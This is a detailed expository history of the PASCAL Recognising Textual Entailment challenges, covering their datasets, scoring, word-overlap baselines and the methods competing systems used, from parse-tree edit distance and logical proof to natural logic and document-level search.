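| A tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp in Iowa | Four boy scouts were killed by a tornado | Unknown | The dead may include adults |
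| Admiral Kuroyedov was in charge of the Russian navy during the *Kursk* disaster | Kuroyedov caused the *Kursk* disaster | Unknown | Being in charge is not the same as being the cause |
| Henan and Shandong provinces report child deaths from a virus | Shandong is not far from Henan | Unknown | T does not mention the distance |

Shandong in fact borders Henan, so the last hypothesis is true. "Unknown" means only that T does not settle the question.

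The idea of a third answer was circulating soon after RTE-1. *Towards a Better Understanding of Applied Textual Entailment* (Garoufi, 2007) describes an annotation scheme that Crouch, one of the three PARC critics of the challenge, had published with other colleagues in 2005. The scheme marked each hypothesis as true, false or unknown. It also recorded whether the inference was strict or plausible, and whether it depended on knowledge of language or of the world.

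In 2007 NIST ran an optional pilot in which systems gave three-way answers to the RTE-3 test pairs and justified their decisions. *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) reports that contradictions were hard for systems to detect and made up only about 10% of the pairs. The justifications were even harder to evaluate. Six judges, standing in for future users, rated how understandable and correct each one was, and Voorhees found that their ratings of the same justification differed significantly. RTE-4 kept the three-way answers but not the justifications.

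Systems are also hard to compare because contradictions are rare. At ten per cent, a set of 800 pairs contains about 80 contradictions, and if a system recognises half of them, the margin of error on that figure is about 11 percentage points either way. *Contradictions and Justifications* shows that a three-way test needs many more pairs than a two-way test to compare systems with the same confidence.

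In RTE-4 and RTE-5, the organisers fixed the shares at 50% entailed, 35% unknown and 15% contradicted, which made contradictions 30% of the non-entailed pairs. Garoufi had found the same proportion in a sample of 100 non-entailed pairs from RTE-2, so the new split was close to what the annotators had produced without aiming for it. These proportions are weak evidence of how common contradictions are in ordinary text, because the annotators chose all of the pairs by hand.

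de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, argue that detecting contradictions requires finer distinctions than the usual entailment systems made. Above all, a system has to establish that both texts are about the same event. "The crash killed five people" and "The crash killed seven people" contradict each other if there was one crash, but are compatible if there were two. The three researchers collected contradictions and sorted them into types, and their system included a component that checked whether the two texts shared a topic. It did well on contradictions that arise from negation ("died" and "did not die") or from opposites ("rise" and "fall"). It did worse on types that need a longer chain of inference. The pair about British Airways and Iberia seems to be of this kind, since nothing in H negates or reverses a word in T.

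The three-way scores were low. The best run reached 68.5% in RTE-4 and 68.3% in RTE-5. A system that answered "entailed" every time would have scored 50%, and about a third of the runs did worse (12 of 33 in RTE-4 and 8 of 24 in RTE-5). Between the two years, the lowest score rose from 30.7% to 43.8% and the average from 50.7% to 52.9%, which Bentivogli and colleagues saw as a general improvement. But the median fell from 54.3% to 52.0%, so the average rose largely because the very bad runs disappeared.

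A good three-way score is also weak evidence that a system can recognise contradictions, because a system that never answered "contradicted" could still score up to 85%, far above any real run. The organisers converted every three-way run to two-way answers by merging "contradicted" and "unknown", so the difference between a run's two scores is the share of pairs on which it confused those two answers. The best run in RTE-5 scored 68.3% on three-way answers and 73.5% on two-way answers, which means it confused them on 31 of the 600 pairs. According to Giampiccolo and colleagues, no group in RTE-4 seems to have developed a distinct method for the three-way task.

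### Why the scores do not form a trend

Bentivogli and colleagues give most of the following figures in their overview of the first five challenges. The two-way medians are based on each team's best run, and the three-way medians on all runs.

| | RTE-2 (2006) | RTE-3 (2007) | RTE-4 (2008) | RTE-5 (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development pairs | 800 | 800 | none | 600 |
| Test pairs | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 600 |
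| Average words in T (test) | 28 | 30 | 40 | 99 |
| Teams in the main task | 23 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Best two-way accuracy | 75.4% | 80.0% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| Median two-way accuracy | 59.0% | 61.8% | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| Best three-way accuracy | – | – | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Median three-way accuracy | – | – | 54.3% | 52.0% |

The best score rises by 5 points and then falls below its starting value, while the median rises, falls and rises again. The best full run in RTE-1 scored 58.6%, so the best score improved by nearly 17 points from RTE-1 to RTE-2. The overview gives the best RTE-1 result as 70%, which would make the improvement only 5 points, but that figure comes from the Madrid run, which answered only 19% of the test.

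The best scores depend heavily on who competed. In RTE-3, Hickl and Bensley scored 80% with a system trained on a large extra collection of entailment examples, and the next group scored 72%. Hickl and Bensley also had the best two-way run in RTE-4 but are not in the results for RTE-5. The top scores in RTE-2, RTE-4 and RTE-5 also differ by no more than the margin of error, which is about 3 points either way for tests of this size.

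The medians depend on the pairs. Bentivogli and colleagues measured the average word overlap in each dataset and ran the same simple program on all of them. The program counts the words that T and H share, ignoring very common ones such as "the". The table gives the figures for the test sets, and for RTE-4 and RTE-5 the column for all non-entailed pairs combines unknown and contradicted pairs in proportion to their numbers:

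| | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, unknown | Overlap, contradicted | Overlap, all non-entailed | Difference (points) | Accuracy of counting words | Median system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 | 68.6% | – | – | 64.1% | 4.5 | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| RTE-2 | 70.6% | – | – | 63.3% | 7.3 | 54.4% | 59.0% |
| RTE-3 | 69.6% | – | – | 55.5% | 14.1 | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| RTE-4 | 69.0% | 57.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% | 8.4 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
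| RTE-5 | 77.1% | 62.3% | 78.9% | 67.3% | 9.9 | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The difference in word overlap between entailed and non-entailed pairs was largest in RTE-3 (2007), and a program that counted shared words did best that year. It scored 62.4%, higher than the median system. The high scores of 2007 are therefore partly due to an easier test. The next year, the difference in overlap shrank, and both the word-counting program and the median system scored lower.

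Contradicted pairs explain much of this. Their word overlap in RTE-4 was only a point below that of entailed pairs, and in RTE-5 it was higher. This is expected if a contradiction requires both texts to be about the same event, since they will then mention the same people and places. For example, T contains all but one of the words in the full hypothesis about Iberia. Unknown pairs had much less overlap, so a program that counts shared words can reject many of them, but it will tend to accept contradictions.

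The lack of a development set in RTE-4 probably lowered the scores too, as Bentivogli and colleagues suggest. A system that had learned from the RTE-3 pairs how much overlap to expect would have relied on overlap too much. The mix of settings also changed, but this had little effect. Information extraction, the hardest setting throughout, rose from 25% to 30% of the pairs. The average accuracies that the RTE-3 organisers give for each setting imply that the RTE-4 mix would have lowered the average RTE-3 score by only about half a point.

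The word-counting score depends on the details of the program. Counting words gave 54.4% on RTE-2, but *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) mentions that Zanzotto and colleagues reached 60% on the same challenge with another measure of overlap, which was higher than the median system's score that year. The figures in the table are useful for comparing the datasets because the program was the same each time, but other measures of overlap can score higher.

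Following the same groups from year to year gives a better idea of progress than comparing winners. These are their best two-way results:

| Group | RTE-3 | RTE-4 | RTE-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iași (Iftene and colleagues) | 69.1% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| Zanzotto and colleagues | 66.8% | 59.0% | 66.2% |
| Athens (Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos) | 61.8% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Bar-Ilan | 61.1% | 58.4% | 63.8% |

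Three of the four did worse in RTE-4 and then recovered, which fits the explanation that the RTE-4 pairs were harder. Only the Iași group improved every year. Bentivogli and colleagues took the higher average in RTE-5 as a sign of overall progress, because the texts had become much longer. There may have been some progress, but counting words also worked slightly better that year. Like Giampiccolo and colleagues, they warn that results from different years can't really be compared, because the datasets differ.

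### What the pairs required

Garoufi examined all 400 entailed pairs in the RTE-2 test set for a master's thesis at Saarland University. Two annotators matched each part of H with the part of T that supported it and recorded what connected them, such as a synonym, a change from active to passive or a pronoun. Only 25 pairs (6%) required only recognising the same words, and 16 of these came from question answering. In 263 pairs (66%), at least one match required what Garoufi called reasoning. In one pair, T states that global warming will continue if the destruction of the rainforest continues, and H is "Destruction of the rainforest affects the world's weather".

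Garoufi used "reasoning" for whatever the other labels did not cover, including geography, dates, missing words and figures of speech, so the 66% does not mean that two thirds of the pairs needed long arguments. Garoufi acknowledged that this makes the label's frequency hard to compare with the rest. There is no agreement figure because the annotators settled their disagreements by discussion while the guidelines were still changing.

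Garoufi then compared the annotations with the answers of the 41 systems in the challenge. On average, the systems were right about 88% of the time on pairs that required only matching words, and about 63% on those that required reasoning. But the amount of reasoning did not predict which settings were difficult. Summarisation required reasoning most often, in 81% of its entailed pairs, compared with 40% in question answering. Yet it was the easiest setting, with an average accuracy of about 67%, while information extraction was barely above 50%.

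Overlap was a much better predictor. For each pair, Garoufi calculated how well the share of words in common indicated the right label, using the overlap itself for entailed pairs and one minus the overlap for the others. The average was highest in summarisation, at about 0.64, and lowest in information extraction, at about 0.50, where overlap was no help. The systems' accuracy across the four settings followed the same pattern. Four settings are not many, but the annotators made the summarisation pairs by deleting what T did not support, which would produce this result. Garoufi doubted that research could advance much on datasets that rewarded such simple methods.

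In *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, Peter Clark sets statistics aside and asks what a reader has to know. He works through about 20 pairs, most of which a system called BLUE had got wrong. The pairs are not a representative sample, so they show what kinds of knowledge the test could require but not how often it did.

Three of them are non-entailed pairs in which every word of H has a match in T:

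- T lists "a Russian cosmonaut, an American astronaut and U.S. billionaire tourist Charles Simonyi", and H is "Charles Simonyi is a Russian cosmonaut". A system has to see that the list names three different people.
- T gives the price of a text message sent from abroad as about 29 cents and the limit for a voice call as 46 cents, and H is "A roaming text cost 46 euro cents".
- T gives the price of one share in Sun Microsystems as $4.97, and H is "The price of Sun Microsystems is $4.97".

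BLUE accepted all three. Clark thought "entailed" would have been a reasonable label for the last one, because people often quote a share price as the price of the company. It looks absurd only because T also mentions a possible takeover for $6.5 billion.

Some entailed pairs required several steps. One T reports three bombings, with 10 people killed south of Baghdad, "more than 30" killed in "the capital" and an unspecified number killed in Abu Ghraib. H is that three major bombings in Iraq killed more than 40 people in less than a week. A system has to add the numbers, supply the word "people" after "30", and know that all three places are in Iraq. Each step is easy for a reader, but a system that fails at any of them cannot justify the answer.

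Other pairs depend on familiar patterns of events. In one, a candidate for the leadership of a Canadian party drops out "in order to back" a rival, Bob Rae, and H is that the candidate supports Rae. T also calls the two men rivals, which seems to conflict with H unless the reader knows that defeated candidates often endorse their opponents. Clark found that DIRT, a collection of paraphrase rules learned automatically from text, contained the rule that someone who backs a person is a supporter of that person. It was harder to work out from the rest of T that the rivalry was over.

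## 2005 to 2008: how the competing systems decided

The systems in these challenges ranged from programs that only counted words to programs that searched for logical proofs. Two pairs from the RTE-2 test set show how the main methods worked and where they failed. De Marneffe, MacCartney and colleagues discuss both in *Learning to distinguish valid textual entailments*, which describes Stanford University's entry.

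| | Text (shortened) | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court pair | Tokyo's High Court has rejected an appeal for compensation by 10 Chinese survivors | Tokyo's High Court approves an appeal for compensation by 10 Chinese survivors | Not entailed |
| Takeover pair | PeopleSoft bought JD Edwards in June 2003 | JD Edwards belongs to PeopleSoft | Entailed |

### Weighted word overlap

The simplest systems used a weighted overlap score like that of Monz and de Rijke. Suppose a name weighs 4, any other content word 2, and a word like "the" or "by" 0. In the court pair, the words of H weigh 20 in total, and only "approves" is missing from T, so the score is 18/20 = 0.90. In the takeover pair, counting "JD Edwards" as one name, the words of H weigh 10 in total, and only "belongs" is missing, so the score is 8/10 = 0.80.

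No threshold classifies both pairs correctly. At 0.75 the system accepts both, at 0.95 it rejects both, and at 0.85 it accepts the false pair and rejects the true one.

Many systems also gave partial credit when T contained a word similar to the missing one. Jijkoun and de Rijke, for example, wrote a paper for PASCAL's proceedings on recognising entailment by lexical similarity. Partial credit helps with synonyms, but similarity measures also tend to give high scores to words that merely occur in similar contexts. The Stanford NLP Group lists a case in which its own system matched "hit" with "shot", so that "Kerry hit Bush hard on his conduct on the war in Iraq" seemed to support "Kerry shot Bush". Courts both approve and reject appeals, so the two verbs occur in similar contexts, and partial credit would probably push the court pair's score even closer to 1.

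### Edit distance between parse trees

Word overlap ignores grammar. "Latvia defeated Turkey" contains every word of "Turkey defeated Latvia", so the score is 1. In RTE-1, Milen Kouylekov and Bernardo Magnini compared parse trees instead, in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. Their program looked for the cheapest way to turn the tree of T into the tree of H by deleting, inserting and replacing words:

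distance(T, H) = cost of the cheapest edits from T to H / cost of inserting all of H

The system declared an entailment if the distance was below a threshold estimated from the development pairs. Deleting a word added nothing to the distance, because T usually contains much that H leaves out. Inserting a word added its weight, and replacing a word v with a word w added weight(w) × (1 − similarity(v, w)).

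With the weights used above, the distance from "Latvia defeated Turkey" to "Turkey defeated Latvia" is 4/10 = 0.40, because the program has to delete one name and reinsert it on the other side of the verb. A strict enough threshold will therefore reject this pair, which word overlap cannot do.

On the other two pairs, edit distance does worse than overlap. The court pair only requires replacing "rejected" with "approves", so its distance is at most 2/20 = 0.10. In the takeover pair, the companies swap places and the verb changes, so the distance is (4 + 2)/10 = 0.60. The false pair now looks much closer than the true one. The program correctly detects the swap, but it has no rule that "X bought Y" implies "Y belongs to X".

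### Aligning first and deciding afterwards

Comparing two trees also produces an alignment, which links each word of H to a word of T or to nothing. By 2006 several groups were searching for the best alignment and judging entailment by its quality. De Marneffe and colleagues argued that this confuses finding which parts of T and H correspond with deciding whether T supports H.

One of their pairs shows the problem. In T, Ahmadinejad attacks a "threat" by four countries to bring Iran's nuclear activity before the UN Security Council. H is "Ahmadinejad attacked the UN Security Council". The correct alignment links the things attacked, "threat" in T and "UN Security Council" in H, but this match carries a high penalty. Linking the council in H to the later mention of it in T carries a lower penalty, because all the words then match perfectly and only one grammatical link is broken.

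A system has to tolerate some grammatical differences between the two sentences in a pair. For example, someone who reads that Bill went to Lyons to study French farming practices can conclude that Bill studied French farming. Because the system allows such differences, a search for the best-scoring alignment tends to hide the evidence against entailment.

A system that adds up separate costs for words and links can misjudge entailment even when its alignment is right. "Dogs barked loudly" entails "Dogs barked", but "No dogs barked loudly" does not entail "No dogs barked". The cost of deleting "loudly" is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the word "no". A system that overlooks "could" will also find a perfect match for "Oil prices soared" in a report that oil prices "could soar".

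The Stanford system therefore worked in stages. It first parsed both texts and aligned them, ignoring negation and scoring opposites as highly as synonyms. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how much each clue should count, then used 54 features of the aligned pair to decide whether T entailed H. In the court pair, the aligner could link "approves" with "rejected". If the two verbs were on the system's list of some 40,000 contrasting pairs, a feature then recorded that T and H contained opposites and that either both or neither were negated. Other features recorded mismatched dates and numbers, words like "could", and phrases that H added.

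The system got the takeover pair wrong because it had no rule connecting buying with belonging. Adding rules could introduce new errors. The system correctly inferred that a "Salvadoran politician" comes from El Salvador, but it also concluded that "Vietnam veteran Dan Shermock" comes from Vietnam.

Accuracy was about 67% on the development pairs and 60.5% on the test pairs. De Marneffe and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, in which a program learns accidents of its training data. Many of the features applied to only a few pairs, so their weights could easily be wrong. For example, the system learned to count a date modifier added to H as slight evidence for entailment, which surprised the researchers. When they set the weights by intuition instead, the system did just as well on the development pairs but scored 57.6% on the test pairs.

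### Logical proof

A theorem prover needs T and H as formulas. In simplified form, the takeover pair becomes:

- T: bought(PeopleSoft, JD Edwards)
- H: belongs_to(JD Edwards, PeopleSoft)

Logic alone does not connect the two predicates, so the prover also needs an axiom stating that, for all x and y, if x bought y then y belongs to x. The proof then takes one step, but it is impossible without the axiom, even though the conclusion is obvious to a reader.

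Bos and Markert (2005), in *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference*, found that theorem proving depended heavily on background knowledge that was not readily available, so they added a model builder, a program that constructs a small imaginary situation in which a set of formulas is true. They used it to build one situation for T alone and another for T and H together. If adding H barely enlarges the situation, H contains little new information and is more likely to follow from T. This gives a usable answer even when the background knowledge is incomplete.

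In the takeover pair, both situations contain the same two companies, which is a sign of entailment. But T and H in the court pair also share the same court, appeal and survivors. Unless the program has an axiom that a court cannot both reject and approve an appeal, the model builder will treat this pair much as word overlap does.

Strict proofs were fairly reliable but rare. MacCartney and Manning report in the *Proceedings of the ACL-PASCAL Workshop on Textual Entailment and Paraphrasing* (2007), the RTE-3 workshop papers, that when Bos and Markert's logical system for RTE-2 accepted a pair, it was right 76% of the time. But it accepted only about 4% of the pairs. On a test of 800 pairs, that is about 32 accepted, 24 of them correctly. A system that accepted those 32 and rejected the other 768 would have an accuracy of only 52%.

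Most of such a system's correct answers are also poor evidence of understanding. A prover that cannot derive H in the court pair will correctly reject it, but it would do the same if its lexicon did not contain the word "approves".

In *Recognising Textual Entailment with Robust Logical Inference*, Bos and Markert compared word overlap and logical inference with a hybrid of the two. For the hybrid, they gave the results of both methods to a standard machine-learning program, which could rely on overlap when logical inference produced no useful result.

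Language Computer Corporation (LCC), a company in Texas, made proof itself less strict. Its prover, COGEX, uses abductive reasoning, which means it can assume a step it cannot prove. Each assumption lowers the proof's score, and the system accepts the pair if the final score is high enough. A missing axiom about buying and belonging would lower the takeover pair's score without ruling the pair out.

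The company's system scored 55% in RTE-1. *COGEX at RTE3* (Tatu and Moldovan, 2007) reports 72.25% for the 2007 version, the second-best result that year. By then COGEX had a large set of axioms about the world, derived from WordNet, and information about the timing of events. But when a prover can skip steps, the score it gives a pair partly measures how much of H is left unsupported, as weighted word overlap does, so the 72.25% is not the share of pairs that logic could decide.

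### Many features and 200,000 extra examples

The best results in RTE-2 and RTE-3 came from another LCC team, Andrew Hickl and colleagues. *Methods for Using Textual Entailment in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Harabagiu and Hickl, 2006) describes the system behind the RTE-2 result. It aligned phrases of T and H, looked for paraphrases of them on the web, and passed a long list of features to a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of tests to each pair. The features included the longest string of words the two texts shared, whether aligned names had the same grammatical role, and whether the texts contained opposites.

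In the court pair, the long shared string and the matching roles are evidence for entailment, while "rejected" and "approves" are evidence against it. How the decision tree balances these depends on its training examples, and 800 development pairs contain few cases of any particular combination. The team therefore collected many more examples automatically from news stories:

| Pair of texts | Assumed answer | Number |
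|---|---|---|
| First sentence of a story and its headline, if they share a name or noun phrase | Entailed | about 101,000 |
| Two consecutive sentences that mention the same name | Not entailed | 98,000 |
| Two sentences linked by an expression such as "but", "in contrast" or "even though" | Not entailed | 21,000 |

In one supposedly entailed pair, the story begins with an Olympic official who was "consistently drunk" while inspecting Stockholm's bid, and the headline is "Officials Say IOC Member Was Drunk". The numbers in the table add up to 220,000, but Harabagiu and Hickl report 201,000 with their results. The abstract of a talk on the system, *Recognizing Textual Entailment with LCC's GROUNDHOG System* (2007), gives 200,000.

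Nobody checked the labels individually. Burger and Ferro at MITRE had the idea of using headlines. Shivade, Raghavan and Patwardhan (2016) note in *Addressing Limited Data for Textual Entailment Across Domains* that only an estimated 70% of Burger and Ferro's pairs were correct. Hickl and colleagues required a shared name or phrase to filter out some of the incorrect pairs.

The extra examples still made a large difference on the RTE-2 test:

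| Setting | Trained on 800 pairs | With the extra examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 57.5% | 69.5% |
| Information extraction | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Information retrieval | 62.0% | 74.5% |
| Summarisation | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| All settings | 65.25% | 75.38% |

The extra examples raised the number of correct answers by 81 out of 800 pairs, far more than chance would explain, and accuracy rose in all four settings. Without them, the system would have scored above the median of 59.0% but well below the best score.

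The next year was different. The organisers' overview of RTE-3 mentions the large corpus of examples as a reason for the 80% that Hickl and Jeremy Bensley scored. But Hickl and Bensley, in the same volume, report that they trained the classifier for their official run on only the 800 development pairs. They had also assembled 100,000 extra pairs, but used them in that run only for statistics on which words tend to occur together in T and H, which helped with alignment. After the contest they trained the classifier on larger sets:

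| Training pairs | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 800 (official run) | 80.4% | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 81.5% | 0.89 |
| 25,000 | 82.3% | 0.88 |
| 50,000 | 81.3% | 0.84 |
| 100,000 | 80.5% | 0.80 |

The largest set added one correct answer out of 800 but made the ranking of the pairs clearly worse. Even the best result, with 25,000 pairs, is within the margin of error of the official score.

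Hickl and Bensley thought that a new step in their system had made the extra examples unnecessary. Before comparing T with H, the system broke each into simple statements that its author is committed to, including the presuppositions that Zaenen and colleagues had discussed. In one T, a ship is named for Harriet Lane, the niece of President James Buchanan, "who served as Buchanan's White House hostess". From this sentence the system derived 30 statements, among them "Harriet Lane served at the White House" and "A Revenue Cutter was named for Harriet Lane". It then looked for the statement that best matched H.

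For the hypothesis "Harriet Lane worked at the White House", the list contains a statement that differs from it in only one word. For "Harriet Lane owned a Revenue Cutter", the closest statement is about the ship's name, and having a ship named after you does not mean you own it. The classifier can decide both cases more easily this way than by comparing each hypothesis with the whole sentence. In a test on RTE-2 pairs, the new aligner chose the right statement 89.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the team's previous aligner. A final check for contradictions raised accuracy on RTE-3 from about 78.6% to 80.4%.

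The team may also have had a slight advantage. The RTE-3 organisers used output from LCC's question-answering and information-extraction systems in preparing the data, and Hickl was one of the people who provided the extraction systems. The company's tools may have worked better on familiar kinds of text. But Hickl and Bensley did worst on information extraction, scoring 67.5%, compared with 90% on question answering.

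Extra examples did not always help. Shivade and colleagues mention that Zanzotto and Pennacchiotti collected pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles and saw no improvement on any of the first three challenges. The large gain in RTE-2 therefore seems to have depended on the system as well as on the amount of data. Examples had become easy to collect, however. *Unsupervised Resource Creation for Textual Inference Applications* (2008) describes the automatic creation of more than a million entailment pairs and 500,000 contradictions, and reports that more than 90% of the labels were correct.

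Harabagiu and Hickl also tried entailment inside an application, as the founders of the challenge had hoped. They took 500 factual questions from the TREC contests and a question-answering system that used no other kind of inference. On questions where the system recognised the type of answer, such as a person or a place, it answered 32.0% correctly. Discarding answers that the entailment system rejected raised this to 44.1%, and using entailment to rank the retrieved passages raised it to 52.4%. They could not use the contest version of the entailment system unchanged, and first retrained it on 5,000 question-answer pairs. Even so, the experiment shows that a system that is wrong on a quarter of the RTE-2 pairs can be useful.

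### Natural logic

MacCartney and Manning looked for a method between matching words and translating whole sentences into formulas. Like Kouylekov and Magnini's program, their program, NatLog, turns T into H by a series of edits. NatLog works out how each edit affects the truth of the sentence, whereas the earlier program added up a penalty for each edit.

The method depends on monotonicity, which describes what happens when a word becomes broader or narrower. Let x ⊑ y mean that x entails y or, for single words, that x is at least as specific as y, as in "penguin" ⊑ "bird". An expression f is then

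- upward-monotone if x ⊑ y implies f(x) ⊑ f(y), and
- downward-monotone if x ⊑ y implies f(y) ⊑ f(x).

Most expressions are upward-monotone, which means a term can be replaced by a more general one, so someone who danced the tango in Paris danced in France. Negation is downward-monotone and allows replacement by a more specific term, so someone who did not dance did not dance the tango. "Without", "few" and "if" also reverse the direction, as does "every" for the noun that follows it. Two reversals cancel out, so a word inside two such expressions can again be replaced by a more general one.

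MacCartney and Manning use the sentence "Every meal without wine is a terrible crime". Suppose this is T and H is "Every dinner without drink is a crime":

| Edit | Change | Position of the word | Does the result follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| meal → dinner | Narrower | Downward, after "every" | Yes |
| wine → drink | Broader | Upward, inside both "every" and "without" | Yes |
| terrible crime → crime | Broader | Upward, after "is" | Yes |

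All three edits preserve truth, so T entails H. If H were instead "Every meal is a terrible crime", T would contain all of H's words, and overlap would give a perfect score. But H would not follow, because deleting "without wine" broadens the group of meals in a downward position.

In the court pair, the edit replaces a word with its opposite. NatLog classifies this as exclusion, meaning that the two statements cannot both be true, so its "no" rests on a contradiction rather than on a failure to find a proof. NatLog cannot handle the takeover pair, because belonging is neither broader nor narrower in meaning than buying, and the system has no edit for moving a name to another place in the sentence.

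MacCartney and Manning tested NatLog on 183 of the FraCaS problems from the 1990s, leaving out those with several premises or no clear answer. They knew of no earlier system with a published score on the set. NatLog solved 60% of the problems overall, including 84% of the 44 about quantifiers but only 28% of the 25 about ellipsis, where the reader has to supply missing words. Some mistakes came from words like "former", which NatLog treated as ordinary adjectives that it could safely delete, even though a former student is not a student.

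On the RTE-3 test, NatLog accepted 24% of the pairs and was right about 68% of those, but its accuracy over all pairs was 57.4%. Most of the pairs required paraphrases, reasoning about time or other things it was not designed to handle. The texts also differed more from the hypotheses, so the program needed more edits, and a mistake in one can make the answer wrong. If a program judges each edit correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten edits right about 60% of the time.

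A system can handle "every" and "without" well and still do badly on RTE pairs, because few of them depend on such words. MacCartney and Manning therefore used NatLog to correct the scores of Stanford's general system, which raised accuracy from 60.5% to 63.6%, a gain of 25 correct pairs. Abzianidze's *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning* later combined natural logic with a theorem prover in a system called LangPro. LangPro had almost perfect precision on another entailment dataset, and its answers were reliable enough to reveal doubtful labels in the data.

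### Why counting words was hard to beat

In the RTE-3 workshop volume, Burchardt, Reiter and colleagues at Saarland University and the University of Heidelberg compared deep analysis with word counting. Their system analysed the grammar of T and H and labelled the kinds of situation they describe, so that "buy", "sell" and "purchase" all counted as the same kind. The researchers compared the 47 features calculated from this analysis with a single number, the share of H's content words that also occur in T.

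They trained and tested both versions on nine combinations of data from RTE-2 and RTE-3. Word overlap alone beat the 47 features in all nine. For example, after training on the RTE-2 development pairs, word overlap scored 66.6% on the RTE-3 development pairs, while the 47 features scored 57.9%. Using only three of the 47 features usually helped, which suggests that many of the others added more noise than information. On the official test, a version with these three features scored 62.6%, and adding word overlap made almost no difference.

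Roth and Sammons got a similar result in the same challenge. Their program for comparing individual words scored 62.6%, while the one for comparing the relations between words scored 59.8%. They still thought that comparing relations had better long-term prospects.

This is partly because word overlap was correlated with the right answer in these datasets, particularly in RTE-3. A complex method has to improve on overlap, which can be measured for every pair, by using clues that usually apply to only a few pairs. For example, Bos and Markert's proofs covered only 4% of the test pairs and gave the right answer on 76% of those. If word overlap already gave the right answer on 60% of the same pairs, following the proofs instead would add only about five correct answers in 800.

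Complex systems could also fail in more ways. A parsing error could cause an alignment error, which then gave the classifier wrong input, whereas a program that counted words needed no parser. With 800 training pairs, a classifier can estimate the importance of one feature quite well, but with 47 features it will fit patterns that occur by chance.

A score near the median was therefore no evidence that a system could do more than count words. Systems that used grammar or logic got some pairs right through inferences that word counting could not make. Their total scores were still similar to those of simpler systems, because overall accuracy counted a correct inference and a lucky match the same way. Combining the methods sometimes improved results, as it did for MacCartney and Manning.

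### Removing one resource at a time

In RTE-5, each team had to remove its knowledge resources one at a time, so that the organisers could see which ones actually helped. Bentivogli and colleagues received 82 of these ablation tests, of which 38 met the requirements. The others removed several things at once or removed something other than a knowledge resource. These are the results for the resources that more than one test covered:

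| Resource | Contents | Tests | Removal lowered accuracy | No change | Removal raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Word meanings and relations | 19 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| VerbOcean | Relations between verbs | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopaedia articles | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| FrameNet | Kinds of situation and their participants | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DIRT | Learned paraphrase rules | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

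WordNet added 4 percentage points to accuracy in two runs, or about 24 of the 600 test pairs. In another run, removing it raised accuracy by 2 points. Even if WordNet had no real effect, removing it could easily lower accuracy in nine runs and raise it in seven, just as 16 coin tosses could produce nine heads.

Knowing what words mean may still help a system recognise entailment. Bentivogli and colleagues warn that the tests are not really comparable, because the teams used WordNet in different ways. If a system also had another list of synonyms, removing WordNet might change little because the other list covered the same words. A system that uses WordNet only to find more matches will raise the scores of false pairs as well as true ones. It may correctly match "purchase" with "buy", but also match words in senses that do not fit the sentence.

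How a system uses its knowledge matters as much as how much it has. To decide the takeover pair, a system needs to know that buying is connected to belonging and that the buyer becomes the owner. A score for how closely "buy" and "belong" are related supplies only part of this. Clark's Boeing team had one of the two runs that gained 4 points from WordNet, but in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* he conceded that knowledge-intensive methods had not been very successful in the challenges. He still expected that an intelligent system would eventually need such knowledge and have to reason with it.

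## 2009 to 2011: searching documents for entailing sentences

Until 2009, annotators prepared every pair so that a reader could judge it without seeing any other text, and half the pairs in each test were entailed. But an application such as a summarisation program reads articles full of expressions like "he" and "the company", whose meaning depends on other text, and most of the sentences it compares have little to do with each other. Bentivogli and colleagues report that both organisers and competitors at the RTE-4 workshop in 2008 stressed the need for more realistic tests.

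The organisers therefore added a pilot task to RTE-5, in which systems searched whole news articles. A version of it became the main task in RTE-6 (2010) and RTE-7 (2011), which no longer used isolated pairs. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues explain in *The Sixth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that most systems seemed ready for the change. The organisers also wanted data with a realistic share of entailments.

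### One hypothesis, many sentences

For each topic, a system received ten news articles and a list of hypotheses, and had to find the sentences in the articles that entailed each hypothesis. An example in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* comes from reports in August 2005 that the cyclist Lance Armstrong had used EPO, a banned drug. H is "Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner". These are three of the sentences that entail it:

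| Sentence (shortened) | What a system has to work out |
|---|---|
| A laboratory director attacked claims that "seven-time Tour de France winner Lance Armstrong" had taken EPO | Only that the description applies to Armstrong |
| A front-page story suggested that "the Texan" had used EPO "during his first Tour win in 1999" | "The Texan" is Armstrong, and "Tour" is the Tour de France |
| Armstrong, "who retired after his seventh yellow jersey victory last month", has always denied doping | The yellow jersey goes to the winner of the Tour de France |

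In the earlier challenges, an annotator would probably have replaced "the Texan" with Armstrong's name. Now a system had to work out who the Texan was and could use all ten articles to do it. It also had to read each text as of its publication date, so a sentence from 2005 keeps its label even though cycling's governing body took away Armstrong's Tour titles in 2012.

Some sentences required further steps. One hypothesis in the 2009 pilot was "Seven submariners were onboard the AS-28", a Russian mini-submarine that got caught in fishing nets. The annotators accepted a sentence reporting that "it" was carrying six sailors and a representative of the manufacturer. A system has to identify "it" as the AS-28, add one to six, and count the representative as a submariner, although some readers would not count him or her as one.

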